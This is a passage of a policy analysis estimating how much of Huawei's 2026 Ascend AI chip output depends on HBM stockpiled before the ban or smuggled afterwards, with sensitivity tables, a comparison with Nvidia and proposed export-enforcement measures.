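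Capacity is a problem too. HardverFokusz.hu describes CXMT's stacks as eight layers high. That is enough for the 96 GB version of the 950DT, but the 144 GB version and the 960DT need twelve layers. Suppose 40% of eight-layer stacks work and every layer is equally likely to cause a failure. The yield for twelve layers would then be:

0.40^(12/8) = 25%

A twelve-layer stack also uses 50% more dies than an eight-layer one, so CXMT would need about 2.4 times as many dies for each working stack. This may be why Huawei added a 96 GB version of the 950DT after announcing a 144 GB one.

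### Why Huawei built a chip around slower memory

The 950PR lets Huawei sell an accelerator that probably needs no HBM, because prefill depends less on memory bandwidth. The timing supports Epoch AI's view that the chip uses something close to LPDDR phone memory. Huawei began mass production in the first quarter of 2026, when CXMT was making LPDDR in quantity but very little HBM. CXMT may also have made a custom memory for Huawei. Memory from a single supplier wouldn't need to follow an industry standard.

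The choice saves a lot of HBM. Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026. If each had used eight 16 GB stacks, as the 910C does, they would have needed 7.5 million stacks, allowing for packaging losses. That is more than half of China's original stockpile.

Slower memory can also be a reasonable design choice even without a shortage. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 uses graphics memory instead of HBM, and it matches the 950PR's 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth and its peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI suggests that American AI companies may be using the RTX Pro 6000 for prefill too.

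Huawei's planned 960PR seems likely to use a similar kind of memory to the 950PR, although Huawei hasn't said so. Both have 12.5 GB/s of bandwidth for each gigabyte of memory, compared with 33 GB/s for the 960DT.

However, a prefill chip doesn't remove the need for HBM. An operator can split the work between the two types of chip but still needs enough fast ones to generate the answers. Using 950PRs for that stage would limit each user to about half the speed of a 910C.

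### Who makes Huawei's own HBM?

Huawei has not said who makes the DRAM in HiBL and HiZQ, the memory in its 950PR and 950DT accelerators. 东方财富网's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示自研HBM、逻辑堆叠等技术* (2026) says the 950 series already carries this self-developed HBM, but gives only the capacities and bandwidths from Huawei's roadmap.

CXMT is an obvious candidate to replace foreign suppliers. But according to 凤凰网, CXMT is probably making standard HBM3E that it can sell to many customers, while Huawei follows a separate custom design for its Ascend chips. If so, CXMT's progress is weaker evidence about the memory supply for the Ascend 950DT than Epoch AI assumes.

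Relations between CXMT and Huawei may also be poor. According to Wccftech headlines, CXMT charged more than Samsung for DRAM, even to Huawei, and removed Huawei-linked engineers from a research facility. Huawei may therefore struggle to get the 75% share of CXMT's HBM that Epoch AI assumes. *China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026), from the same site, covers CXMT's work on stacked memory that might avoid the need for HBM equipment.

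Huawei will present a custom HBM design on 16 February 2027 at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), a leading chip design conference in San Francisco. 王 (2026), in *华为定制HBM方案曝光*, reports that the design has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4. It includes memory controllers and uses five layers of silicon. Huawei joins whole wafers directly, copper to copper, instead of connecting separate dies with tiny solder bumps.

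The extra connections would let Huawei use slower DRAM. To match the 1.2 TB/s of an HBM3E stack, each connection would have to run at only:

1,200 × 8 ÷ 4,096 = 2.3 Gb/s

That is about the speed of HBM2. Huawei may also find the bonding equipment easier to buy. Epoch AI lists wafer-to-wafer bonding machines as free of US export controls, while the tools that fill a stack's vertical connections with metal are controlled.

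However, bonding whole wafers prevents the manufacturer from choosing only good dies for each stack. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, all five layers will be good in 59% of stacks. At 80%, the share falls to 33%, before counting bonding failures. Spare circuits could make some of the faulty stacks usable.

Capacity may be another limit. Even if all five layers hold memory, each stack would provide only 15 GB at the 950DT's apparent 3 GB a layer. A 960DT would need 20 of these stacks to reach 288 GB, so this design probably isn't meant for that chip unless Huawei uses much larger or denser dies.

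*华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战* (李, 2026) explains that ISSCC requires measurements from real silicon, so Huawei must have made at least test chips. The conference programme doesn't give the chips' capacity, yield or manufacturer. 王 says it is also unclear whether the design is connected to the memory on Huawei's Ascend roadmap.

### What rising prices show

Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that the 950DT's price had risen by about 60% in three months. Reuters reported the same month that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and another Chinese designer, Iluvatar CoreX, had raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose.

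Smuggled memory could account for an increase of that size, but the increase doesn't show that Huawei was buying it. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, so a 60% rise would add $12,000. If the street price of an HBM3E stack rose from $600 to $4,000, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost $13,600 more. But a supplier with few competitors can raise its prices in a shortage whatever it pays for parts, and ordinary DRAM had become more expensive too.

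Reuters' sources also said Chinese chipmakers couldn't get enough advanced memory to increase production. This is better evidence of a shortage than the prices alone. Popa notes that Cambricon's latest sales fell short of expectations as its chip supply tightened. A lack of logic dies could have the same effect, though.

### Whose memory will the 960DT use?

Huawei says in its public roadmap that it will design the 960DT's memory itself. But according to Stan's summary of a report by The Information, Huawei has told some customers that the chip will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some of those customers to find the memory themselves.

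Both could be true if "self-designed" describes Huawei's plan and the Korean memory fills a gap in supply. Huawei could also design a base die and put Korean memory dies on top, but customers would have trouble supplying those dies, because the Korean companies sell HBM as finished stacks. Asking customers to find their own memory makes sense only if the 960DT can use standard stacks, which a chip built solely around a custom interface could not do.

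Some evidence supports Huawei. It has been shipping the 950PR with memory that it says it designed, and it must have working silicon for the ISSCC paper. CXMT's yields are also improving. But the 950PR's memory is much slower than the 960DT's, and the ISSCC design may be years from mass production.

The Information's sources included Huawei customers, who would know what the company had told them. Their account also fits what is known about Chinese production. The 960DT needs full-speed HBM3E in twelve-layer stacks, and CXMT has only just begun making slower, eight-layer stacks. The chip is now due to launch in the first quarter of 2027, which leaves CXMT little time to catch up. The early 960DTs will therefore probably depend on Korean memory.

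Huawei may still be unable to get enough of it. With 20% packaging losses, 100,000 working 960DTs would need a million stacks, which would cost $4 billion at the Shenzhen broker's price. Unless Huawei or its customers have a cheaper source, or a stock they bought before prices rose, the 960DT is likely to be expensive and made in small quantities at first.

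## How much of Ascend production do these channels supply?

Epoch AI's estimates imply that about 15% of the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 depend on foreign HBM that reached China after the ban. Among the Ascends that carry HBM, the share is about 31%. Epoch AI doesn't publish these percentages, which are calculated here from its estimates of how many chips each source of memory can support. It says its smuggling estimate "should be treated as a scenario rather than a point estimate".

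Reasonable changes to a single assumption can move the 15% estimate as low as 5% or as high as 27%. The true figure is probably below 15%, unless unmeasured routes carried a lot of memory. Under any of these assumptions, the stockpile China built before the ban has supplied far more chips than smuggling has.

HBM supply is a sensible basis for estimating Ascend output because memory limits how many accelerators Huawei can finish. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs in 2025, but they forecast only 805,000 finished Ascends because HBM was short. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so if 80% of packages work, every extra million HBM2E stacks would yield about 100,000 more 910Cs.

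### What was left of the stockpile

Epoch AI starts with Huawei's assumed 80% share of the stockpile, 10.4 million stacks of 16 GB each. It then subtracts the memory that Huawei used in late 2024 and in 2025. It puts production in that period at 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. Since only 80% of packages work, Huawei would have used:

(300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.80 = 7.6 million stacks

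That leaves 2.8 million stacks at the start of 2026, enough for:

2.8 million × 0.80 ÷ 8 = 280,000 910Cs

The remainder depends heavily on how many chips Huawei made in 2025, which analysts disagree about. In its separate dataset on AI chip sales, Epoch AI estimates about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs. It also lists the research firm Bernstein's estimate of 350,000 of each and a Bloomberg report of about 300,000 910Cs. The US Commerce Department gave a total of 200,000 Ascends, which Epoch AI thinks may cover only chips made entirely in China.

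The table repeats the stockpile calculation with each estimate, keeping Epoch AI's apparent allowance of 100,000 910Bs and 10,000 910Cs for late 2024. Bloomberg's row uses Epoch AI's figure for the 910B.

| Estimate of 2025 output | 910Bs | 910Cs | Stacks left for 2026 | 910Cs they could supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 2.8 million | 280,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 2.5 million | 250,000 |
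| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 4.6 million | 455,000 |
| Bloomberg | 200,000 | 300,000 | 5.8 million | 580,000 |

Bloomberg's row fits well with Huawei's plans at the time. In late 2025, people familiar with the matter said Huawei would make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025, according to The Japan Times. If Huawei made only 300,000 in 2025, the stockpile could have covered nearly all of the 2026 plan without smuggled memory. Epoch AI estimates that the stockpile could supply almost the same number of 910Cs, about 890,000 in all, but that Huawei made most of them a year earlier.

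The estimate also depends on when Huawei began using the stockpile. Epoch AI counts only late-2024 production against it, although Reuters' sources described heavy buying from early 2024. Epoch AI's dataset puts Huawei's output for all of 2024 at about 400,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs. If all of those chips used stockpiled memory, Huawei would have started 2026 with only 0.9 million stacks, enough for 90,000 910Cs.

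### How Epoch AI turns revenue into smuggled memory

Nobody has counted the stacks that arrived after the ban, so Epoch AI infers them from the revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, the Taiwanese distributor and design firm in SemiAnalysis's allegation. The method has four steps:

1. Take each company's revenue above a normal baseline and treat it as income from smuggled memory.
2. Divide by $15 to get gigabytes.
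3. Assign 80% of the memory to Huawei.
4. Convert the memory into whichever Ascend chip could use it.

The result is 150,000 910Cs' worth of memory in 2025 and enough for 80,000 950DTs, in the 96 GB version, in 2026. Working backwards shows how much excess revenue this takes, if 80% of packages work:

150,000 × 128 GB ÷ 0.80 ÷ 0.80 × $15 = $450 million in 2025

80,000 × 96 GB ÷ 0.80 ÷ 0.80 × $15 = $180 million in 2026

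Faraday's revenue can explain less than half of the 2025 figure. Over three quarters, it exceeded its late-2024 level by a total of NT$6.3 billion, or about $195 million. The other $255 million would have to come from CoAsia. But much of CoAsia's extra revenue may come from the same stacks as Faraday's. Counting Faraday's excess twice gives $390 million, so double counting could explain most of the gap.

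Faraday's excess revenue alone would pay for the HBM in about 65,000 910Cs. This overestimates the number, because Faraday's customers were also paying for logic dies and packaging.

The 2026 estimate is less well supported because Faraday's excess revenue had disappeared by the first quarter and CoAsia's revenue rises with memory prices.

Epoch AI may also have counted some stacks in both the stockpile and the smuggling estimate. The 13 million total includes 1.6 million stacks that may have arrived after the ban. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies a similar number for 2025, 1.9 million including other companies' share. If these are mostly the same stacks, the stockpile could support only about 150,000 910Cs in 2026 instead of 280,000.

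However, Patel and colleagues originally dated all 13 million to before the ban, so the overlap may be small.

### The memory behind 1.5 million chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The table separates the 430,000 910Cs into those that Huawei could have made from the stockpile alone and those it could make only because of smuggling.

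| Source of memory | Chip | Number in 2026 | Share of all Ascends | Share of those with HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably not HBM | 950PR | 750,000 | 50% | – |
| Stockpile | 910C | 280,000 | 19% | 37% |
| Stockpile saved by smuggling in 2025 | 910C | 150,000 | 10% | 20% |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 16% | 32% |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 5% | 11% |

The third row needs some explanation. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei used the memory smuggled in 2025 that same year, which left an equal amount of stockpiled memory for 2026. A laboratory that opened one of those 150,000 chips would find a stack bought before the ban. Huawei couldn't have made the chip without post-rule supply, though, because the stockpile would have run out sooner. Adding these chips to the 80,000 950DTs gives:

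(150,000 + 80,000) ÷ 1,500,000 = 15%

(150,000 + 80,000) ÷ 750,000 = 31%

If the question is how many of the 2026 chips physically contain post-rule memory, the answer is only 80,000, or 5% of the total.

Combining 2025 and 2026 avoids choosing between these methods. Over the two years, Huawei would make 2.3 million Ascends, 1.55 million of them with HBM. The stockpile would supply the HBM for 1.08 million of those, or 70%, while Chinese HBM and post-rule supply would each account for 15%. By these figures, the HBM that Samsung and others sold before the ban took effect would equip almost five times as many accelerators as all the HBM smuggled since.

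### Is the total right?

Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The match only partly supports the total, because half of that total is also a reported Huawei target. Epoch AI took the figure of 750,000 950PRs from a Tom's Hardware article about Huawei's plans and checked only that CXMT could make enough memory for them.

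Sources quoted by The Japan Times gave a lower forecast, saying Huawei would raise production in 2026 to as many as 1.6 million dies. The 910C has two logic dies, and Epoch AI says the 950 does too, so 1.6 million dies would make only about 800,000 of these chips. If actual production is closer to that older plan and post-rule supply still accounts for 230,000 chips, its share of production would be 29%.

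*China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* (Tom's Hardware) cites forecasts by J.P. Morgan and SemiAnalysis that Huawei and Cambricon will together produce more than a million accelerators in 2026. Cambricon's target was 500,000, so Huawei could make far fewer than 1.5 million and the forecasts could still be met.

Revenue provides another rough check on Epoch AI's unit totals. According to a Financial Times headline listed in Ben's Bites' *Sources*, Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Dividing these figures by the unit totals gives average revenue per chip of about $9,400 in 2025 and $8,000 in 2026. A fall is plausible because half of the 2026 chips use cheaper memory.

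The 950DTs are harder to reconcile with the revenue. At the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumes, 320,000 of them would bring in $6.4 billion, leaving only about $4,700 for each of the other 1.18 million chips. Without any 950DTs, those other chips would average about $10,200, much closer to the 2025 figure. CXMT started late with HBM3E, so most of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate may not appear until 2027.

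### Which kind of memory was it?

Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled memory was HBM3 or HBM3E in both years, although Patel and colleagues described a trade in HBM2E. The assumption also conflicts with another part of Epoch AI's model, in which Huawei puts the memory smuggled in 2025 into 910Cs. The 910C is designed for HBM2E, and such chips generally can't run HBM3, which works at a different voltage and divides its connections into channels differently. There are two ways to make the model consistent, and each changes which chips Huawei can build.

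If all the smuggled memory was HBM2E, the estimate for 2025 works as it stands. The memory smuggled in 2026 can't go into 950DTs, so Huawei would have to use it in 910Cs. Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei received 9.6 million GB that year, which would make:

9.6 million × 0.80 ÷ 128 = 60,000 910Cs

If all of it was HBM3 or better, Huawei would have had to save the 2025 memory until the 950DT was ready. Those 24 million GB would make:

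24 million × 0.80 ÷ 96 = 200,000 950DTs

Post-rule supply supports 14% of 2026 output with one HBM generation and 18% with the other. The generation therefore has little effect on the total but a large effect on timing. HBM2E could have become finished accelerators within months of arriving in 2025, while HBM3 would have sat in storage for more than a year.

### The price of a gigabyte

The assumed price of $15 per gigabyte has a much larger effect, because doubling it halves the estimated quantity of memory. It is the midpoint of the $10 to $20 that Epoch AI gives as the usual cost of HBM. The broker quoted by Stan put a single HBM3E unit at about $4,000 in November 2026. That is $111 per gigabyte for a 36 GB stack or $167 for a 24 GB stack, which is 7 to 11 times the price Epoch AI assumes.

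If CoAsia and Faraday had sold memory at that price in 2026, the $180 million of excess revenue would equal enough memory for only 7,000 to 11,000 950DTs. The effect on the 2025 estimate is smaller, because HBM3E then cost several hundred dollars a stack. At $600 a stack, memory would have cost $17 to $25 per gigabyte, and the year's excess revenue would equal enough for 90,000 to 135,000 910Cs.

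Using street prices probably overcorrects, though. The Shenzhen price includes the profits of everyone who handled the memory after it left the distributor, and Faraday's thin margins suggest that it charged far less than a scarcity price. The calculation should use the price CoAsia or Faraday received, which was probably closer to $15 than to $111.

The street price also limits how much memory Huawei would want to buy. A 950DT has four stacks, so with 20% packaging losses each working chip uses five on average. At $4,000 each, five stacks would cost $20,000, as much as Epoch AI expects the whole accelerator to sell for. If the reported 60% price rise took the 950DT to $32,000, Huawei could still make money on a chip built with smuggled memory, but only if the logic dies, packaging and everything else cost less than the remaining $12,000. The memory's price may be one reason Huawei has asked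 some customers to find it themselves.

### Broken stacks and unseen routes

Epoch AI's model accounts for packages that fail in Huawei's supply chain but not for stacks that break when workshops remove them from decoy processors. If half of the stacks survive, the memory smuggled over the two years is enough for 115,000 chips instead of 230,000. If 80% survive, it is enough for 184,000.

Most of these corrections reduce the estimate, though it would rise to 280,000 chips if all the smuggled memory was HBM3 or better. The main reason to raise it further is that Epoch AI looks at the revenue of only two companies, CoAsia and Faraday. The smuggler in The Information's report runs his own design firm, so his trade and that of the rivals he described need not pass through either company.

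The table shows what each change does to Epoch AI's estimate on its own.

| Change to the model | Chips that depend on post-rule supply | All Ascends in 2026 | Share of all | Share of those with HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 230,000 | 1.50 million | 15% | 31% |
| All smuggled memory is HBM2E | 210,000 | 1.48 million | 14% | 29% |
| All smuggled memory is HBM3 or better | 280,000 | 1.55 million | 18% | 35% |
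| Only Faraday's excess revenue in 2025 counts | 65,000 | 1.34 million | 5% | 11% |
| Street prices replace $15 per gigabyte | 97,000–146,000 | 1.37–1.42 million | 7–10% | 16–22% |
| Half of the stacks break during removal | 115,000 | 1.39 million | 8% | 18% |
| Other routes carry as much again | 460,000 | 1.73 million | 27% | 47% |
| No stockpile is left at the start of 2026 | 230,000 | 1.22 million | 19% | 49% |
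| Huawei finishes no 950DTs before 2027 | 150,000 | 1.18 million | 13% | 35% |

Several of these changes could apply at once. If only Faraday's excess revenue counts and half of the stacks broke, post-rule supply would account for about 33,000 chips, or less than 3% of the total.

The route through CoAsia and Faraday probably supports between 3% and 10% of Huawei's 2026 output. To bring the share back to 15%, other routes would have had to carry memory for at least another 90,000 chips. That is possible, but the only evidence for those routes is what smugglers, brokers and buyers have told reporters, and none of them gave volumes.

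The percentages also depend on the estimate for Chinese HBM, which is just as uncertain. Epoch AI says its two timing assumptions about CXMT, the year-end capacity figures and the five-month lag, together cut its 2026 estimate by a factor of four. Without them, Huawei could make about 960,000 chips with Chinese HBM, and the share owed to post-rule supply would fall to 10%. CXMT's late start makes this very unlikely for 2026, but it shows how much a few months' difference in timing can change the percentages.

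### Why SemiAnalysis expected far fewer chips

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would be unable to make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They expected CXMT to produce about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's total for the same year is at least five times as high.

Nearly all of the difference comes from memory that SemiAnalysis left out:

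1,500,000 − 750,000 (slower memory) − 280,000 (stockpile) − 230,000 (smuggling) = 240,000

The remainder is Epoch AI's estimate for chips with Chinese HBM, which is almost the same as SemiAnalysis's. The agreement is partly a coincidence, since the two forecasts concern different chips. SemiAnalysis assumed the 910C, which needs eight stacks, while Epoch AI expects Huawei to use Chinese HBM in the 950DT, which needs four larger ones. Epoch AI also assumes that a quarter of CXMT's output goes to other companies, and it adds some memory from XMC. The two forecasts of CXMT's output are still close, at roughly 32 million gigabytes for SemiAnalysis and 34 million for Epoch AI.

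The 950PR makes the biggest difference. Huawei announced it ten days after the SemiAnalysis article appeared. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale use, but Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage that needs the least bandwidth. SemiAnalysis's forecast was therefore much too low in number of chips, though its point about HBM was more accurate. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make only 240,000 Ascends with HBM, excluding the stockpile and smuggling.

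The two also disagree about when the stockpile runs out. SemiAnalysis expected China to use up its foreign HBM by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI has it lasting into 2026. SemiAnalysis's own production figures show how its date could be right. It counted 507,000 Ascends in 2024, about 50,000 of them 910Cs, and 805,000 in 2025. Together these chips contain 8.1 million stacks. If Huawei received 10.4 million, they would all be gone once packaging losses reached 22%:

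8.1 million ÷ 10.4 million = 78% of stacks in working chips

That is within the range other analysts assume for packaging. Epoch AI's estimate leaves some memory unused, mainly because it assumes that much less of the 2024 production drew on the stockpile.

Shipments of the 910C in 2026 could tell us who is right. If Huawei ships several hundred thousand, it must have had more HBM2E than SemiAnalysis thought, though production figures alone wouldn't show whether the extra memory came from a larger stockpile or from smuggling.

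### How this compares with Nvidia

Ascend chips differ in power, so a count of chips doesn't show how much computing they provide. Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the on-paper performance of one H100, the accelerator that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The 910C counts as 0.81 of an H100, since it performs 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the H100 performs 989 trillion. The 950 counts as about 0.505, because its 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations compare with the H100's 1,979 trillion. Huawei's output in 2026 is therefore:

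430,000 × 0.81 + 1,070,000 × 0.505 = about 890,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's published figure for Huawei's output is 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, worth 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output would be just under 4% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of the uncertainty range, the share reaches only 6%.

By the same conversion, the 230,000 chips that depend on post-rule supply provide as much computing power as about 162,000 H100s. That is 18% of Huawei's output but equal to only 0.7% of Nvidia's. It is also more than all the 950DTs with Chinese HBM provide. Without post-rule supply, Huawei would make just over 3% as much computing power as Nvidia instead of just under 4%.

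Smuggled HBM matters a little more when production is measured by memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a chip can generate text. Chips that depend on smuggled HBM provide 21% of the total bandwidth of Huawei's 2026 output. Their share is higher by this measure because the 950PRs, which make up half of all units, have such low bandwidth.

On-paper figures also overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. On that basis, the 150,000 910Cs attributable to smuggling would be equivalent to 90,000 H100s, compared with 121,000 on paper.

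China gets more computing power from smuggled accelerators than from smuggled memory. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips worth 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about four times what post-rule HBM contributes to Huawei's production in 2026. A smuggled accelerator works as soon as it is installed, whereas a smuggled HBM stack still needs a logic die and a company to package the two together.

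### After the stockpile

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. Huawei plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), so the chip will arrive just as Huawei has to rely on Chinese and smuggled HBM alone. It will also need three times as much memory as the 96 GB version of the 950DT. The amount of smuggled memory that Epoch AI assumes for 2026 would make 80,000 of the older chips but only about 27,000 960DTs:

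9.6 million GB × 0.80 ÷ 288 GB = 27,000

Smugglers would have to triple the amount of memory they bring in just to support the same number of chips.

Epoch AI also considers an extreme case for 2028, in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as it can get from Chinese makers. Epoch expects Chinese memory alone to let Huawei produce just under 1 million H100-equivalents that year, about 1% of Nvidia's output. The smuggled memory would raise the total to roughly 11 million, or 11%.

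Epoch AI calls such a flow "implausibly large", and its other estimates support that judgment. Ten times the domestic supply would be over 70 million stacks of 36 GB and would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. In 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to take 44% of the world's HBM output and to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers. Huawei would therefore have to smuggle in about 40% of all the HBM made that year.

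With that much memory, Huawei would have about as much usable HBM as Nvidia but would produce only a ninth of the computing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's chips to deliver nine times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory by then, because TSMC can make much denser logic dies than SMIC.

A smaller flow could still make a large difference to Huawei. If smugglers brought in only as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied, Huawei's output in 2028 would double to nearly 2 million H100-equivalents. That would take more than 7 million 36 GB stacks. SemiAnalysis says Samsung sold about that many stacks to China in the last weeks before the ban.

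## What has been done to stop these channels, and what more could be done?

Governments have tightened the rules on HBM, but as of early December 2026, no US, South Korean or Taiwanese authority appears to have announced a penalty or prosecution over HBM diverted to China. Warning packaging houses would be the easiest next step, and limiting the memory in low-performance chips would deal with decoy processors most directly. Both would matter much less than a US decision to relax the HBM ban, which China has asked for in trade talks.

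### Rules, but no known cases

BIS has acted mainly by writing rules. After the December 2024 ban, it tightened the requirements for chip factories and packaging houses in January 2025 and again in November 2026. Those later rules are about processors and affect HBM only because packaging houses also handle decoys. BIS also put XMC, the memory maker in Wuhan, on the Entity List in December 2024, as CSIS notes, but that targeted Chinese production.

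In February 2026, AI Frontiers called on BIS to investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies had knowingly supplied HBM in lightly assembled products, so no such inquiry was widely known by then. Nine months later, the smuggler quoted by 서 still spoke of tougher enforcement as yet to come.

BIS may have done more in private. It can send a letter requiring a single company to get a licence for a particular product, without publishing a rule. In November 2024, after TSMC's dies were found in Huawei's accelerators, the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips to China. In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that it had received a similar instruction covering the H20 and any other chip with the same memory bandwidth. A packaging company could have received such a letter about HBM without it becoming public.

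Authorities have been far more active against the smuggling of finished Nvidia hardware. Prosecutors in Keelung, a Taiwanese port city, are investigating the smuggling of AI servers to China, Hong Kong and Macau. On 29 June 2026 they searched 12 sites, including the Taiwan branch of the American server maker Supermicro, according to TechNews. By late July, TechNews reported, seven suspects were in custody, including an Nvidia account manager.

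The US Justice Department is criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. Such work is slow, as the timeline in 商傳媒's *美司法部跨國查非法轉運晶片 約談超速國際前高層黃樂* (2026) shows. The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, and BIS agents inspected its premises with Singapore police in June 2025. The police found too little evidence of a crime in Singapore, and the US inquiry was still open in November 2026.

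An HBM case would probably be harder than one involving a complete Nvidia product, for which Nvidia could give investigators its sales records. With a decoy, investigators would have to trace a component through a distributor, a design firm and a packaging house, in countries where the sale may have broken no local law.

### What a seller or packaging house could notice

Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix adds that it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. In these statements, neither company describes how it checks a distributor's customers. Screening direct buyers against a list of banned names would not catch the decoy trade, because the buyer is an unlisted design firm outside China that does make a chip.

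Memory makers could ask buyers for more information about the processors that will use their HBM. Designing HBM into a processor normally takes months of technical work with the memory supplier, so a genuine customer can name the chip, describe its memory interface and say who will package it. The memory maker could ship only to that packaging company and compare the customer's HBM orders with the number of chips the customer has sold. It could also stop selling to suspicious buyers before a government orders it to. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after US investigators asked for its sales records.

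The packaging house can see things the memory maker can't, such as the relative value of the parts. Memory is about half the production cost of a normal AI chip. If a customer orders packages with six 36 GB stacks of HBM3E and a 16-nanometre logic die of 400 square millimetres, the stacks in each package cost $3,240, at $540 each. A 16-nanometre wafer costs roughly $4,000 and holds about 130 such dies, so each die costs about $30, or about a hundredth as much as the memory.

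The design files may also show that the processor can't use the memory, either because most of a stack's data connections lead nowhere or because the package holds six stacks and the logic die has an interface for only one.

Assembly and testing offer further clues. A customer who asks to leave out the usual resin, or to use solder that melts at a low temperature, should have an engineering reason. A real customer will also want the processor and memory tested together, since one bad stack can ruin the product, but a buyer who plans to throw the processor away has no use for that test. Such a buyer is also unlikely to have software for the chip or a server maker willing to buy it.

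### Warnings to packaging houses

AI Frontiers proposes that BIS issue "red flag" warnings to chipmakers, packaging houses and other vendors about orders in which the memory would be easy to remove after export. A company that ignored a published warning would find it hard to claim later that it didn't know.

BIS could do this without a new law and at almost no cost to itself. It already depends on companies' own checks because, according to CSIS, it has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports.

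A warning would work best on companies with a lot to lose, such as ASE and Amkor, whose largest customers are American. A small packaging house that depends on suspicious orders might ignore it. The government would also have to follow up. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a member of the House wants the government to enforce an existing rule on chipmakers' customer checks.

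Publishing the warning signs would also teach smugglers what to avoid. They could pay for a better processor and connect all the memory properly. But they can't easily hide the most important sign, the absence of ordinary resin holding the stacks in place, because workshops in China would struggle to get the stacks off intact if that resin were used.

### A limit on memory in weak chips

BIS could also narrow the exemption for co-packaged chips to exclude weak processors with a lot of memory. AI Frontiers identifies this exemption as an incentive for smuggling, though its proposed remedies don't include a memory limit.

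BIS could limit a chip's total memory bandwidth, as it already does in its January 2026 rule on chips such as the H200. That rule's ceiling of 6,500 GB/s would be too high for this purpose, because five stacks of HBM3E provide only about 6,000 GB/s. The table shows the effect of an illustrative 1,000 GB/s limit for packages going to China or to Chinese companies elsewhere.

| Package | Total memory bandwidth | Would the limit require a licence? |
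|---|---|---|
| Baidu's first Kunlun, with two HBM2 stacks | 512 GB/s | No |
| Any processor with two HBM2E stacks at 410 GB/s | 820 GB/s | No |
| Any processor with one HBM3E stack | About 1,200 GB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia's H20 | 4,000 GB/s | Yes |
| Decoy with six HBM3E stacks | About 7,200 GB/s | Yes |

Smugglers could still move HBM2E two stacks at a time, but they would need at least four decoy packages for every 910C, instead of the single eight-stack package that is enough today. Even one stack of HBM3E would exceed the limit.

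Some lawful products would need licences too. Certain network processors and programmable chips sold in China carry HBM because they need to store and move data quickly. Many of the older ones have one or two slower stacks and would fall below a limit of 1,000 GB/s. Newer versions with HBM3E would exceed it, and BIS would need staff to review the licence applications. BIS could reduce that work by exempting products from designers it has approved.

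A packaging house can check a bandwidth figure against an order, which it can't do with the undefined phrase "dominant function". With a bandwidth figure in the rule, a company that assembled six stacks of HBM3E for a Chinese buyer could no longer argue that it didn't need a licence. A smuggler could still lie about what is in the package.

### Rewards for informants

In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report export violations. AI Frontiers supports the idea and recommends anonymous reporting and large rewards paid out of penalties. The bill was still a proposal in February 2026.

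Decoy schemes look vulnerable to informants because they need several skilled people. An engineer who lays out the interposer, or a manager who approves the unusual solder, may understand exactly what the package is for. Rival smugglers could also inform on each other. One smuggler told The Information that others were using his route, and he would have more to fear if each of them could earn money by reporting him.

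The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which runs the best-known programme for rewarding informants, pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects. At the same rates, someone who reported $50 million of diverted memory could receive $10 million to $30 million if the seller paid the maximum fine of twice the value of the sales.

BIS would have to collect a fine before it could pay a reward from it, and a design firm in Seoul or a trader in Hong Kong may have no assets that BIS can reach. Rewards would therefore encourage reports about large companies that do business in the US more than about the smugglers. Korean or Taiwanese employees who sent design files to the US government might also be prosecuted at home for leaking trade secrets, and US law could do little to protect them.

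### More money for enforcement

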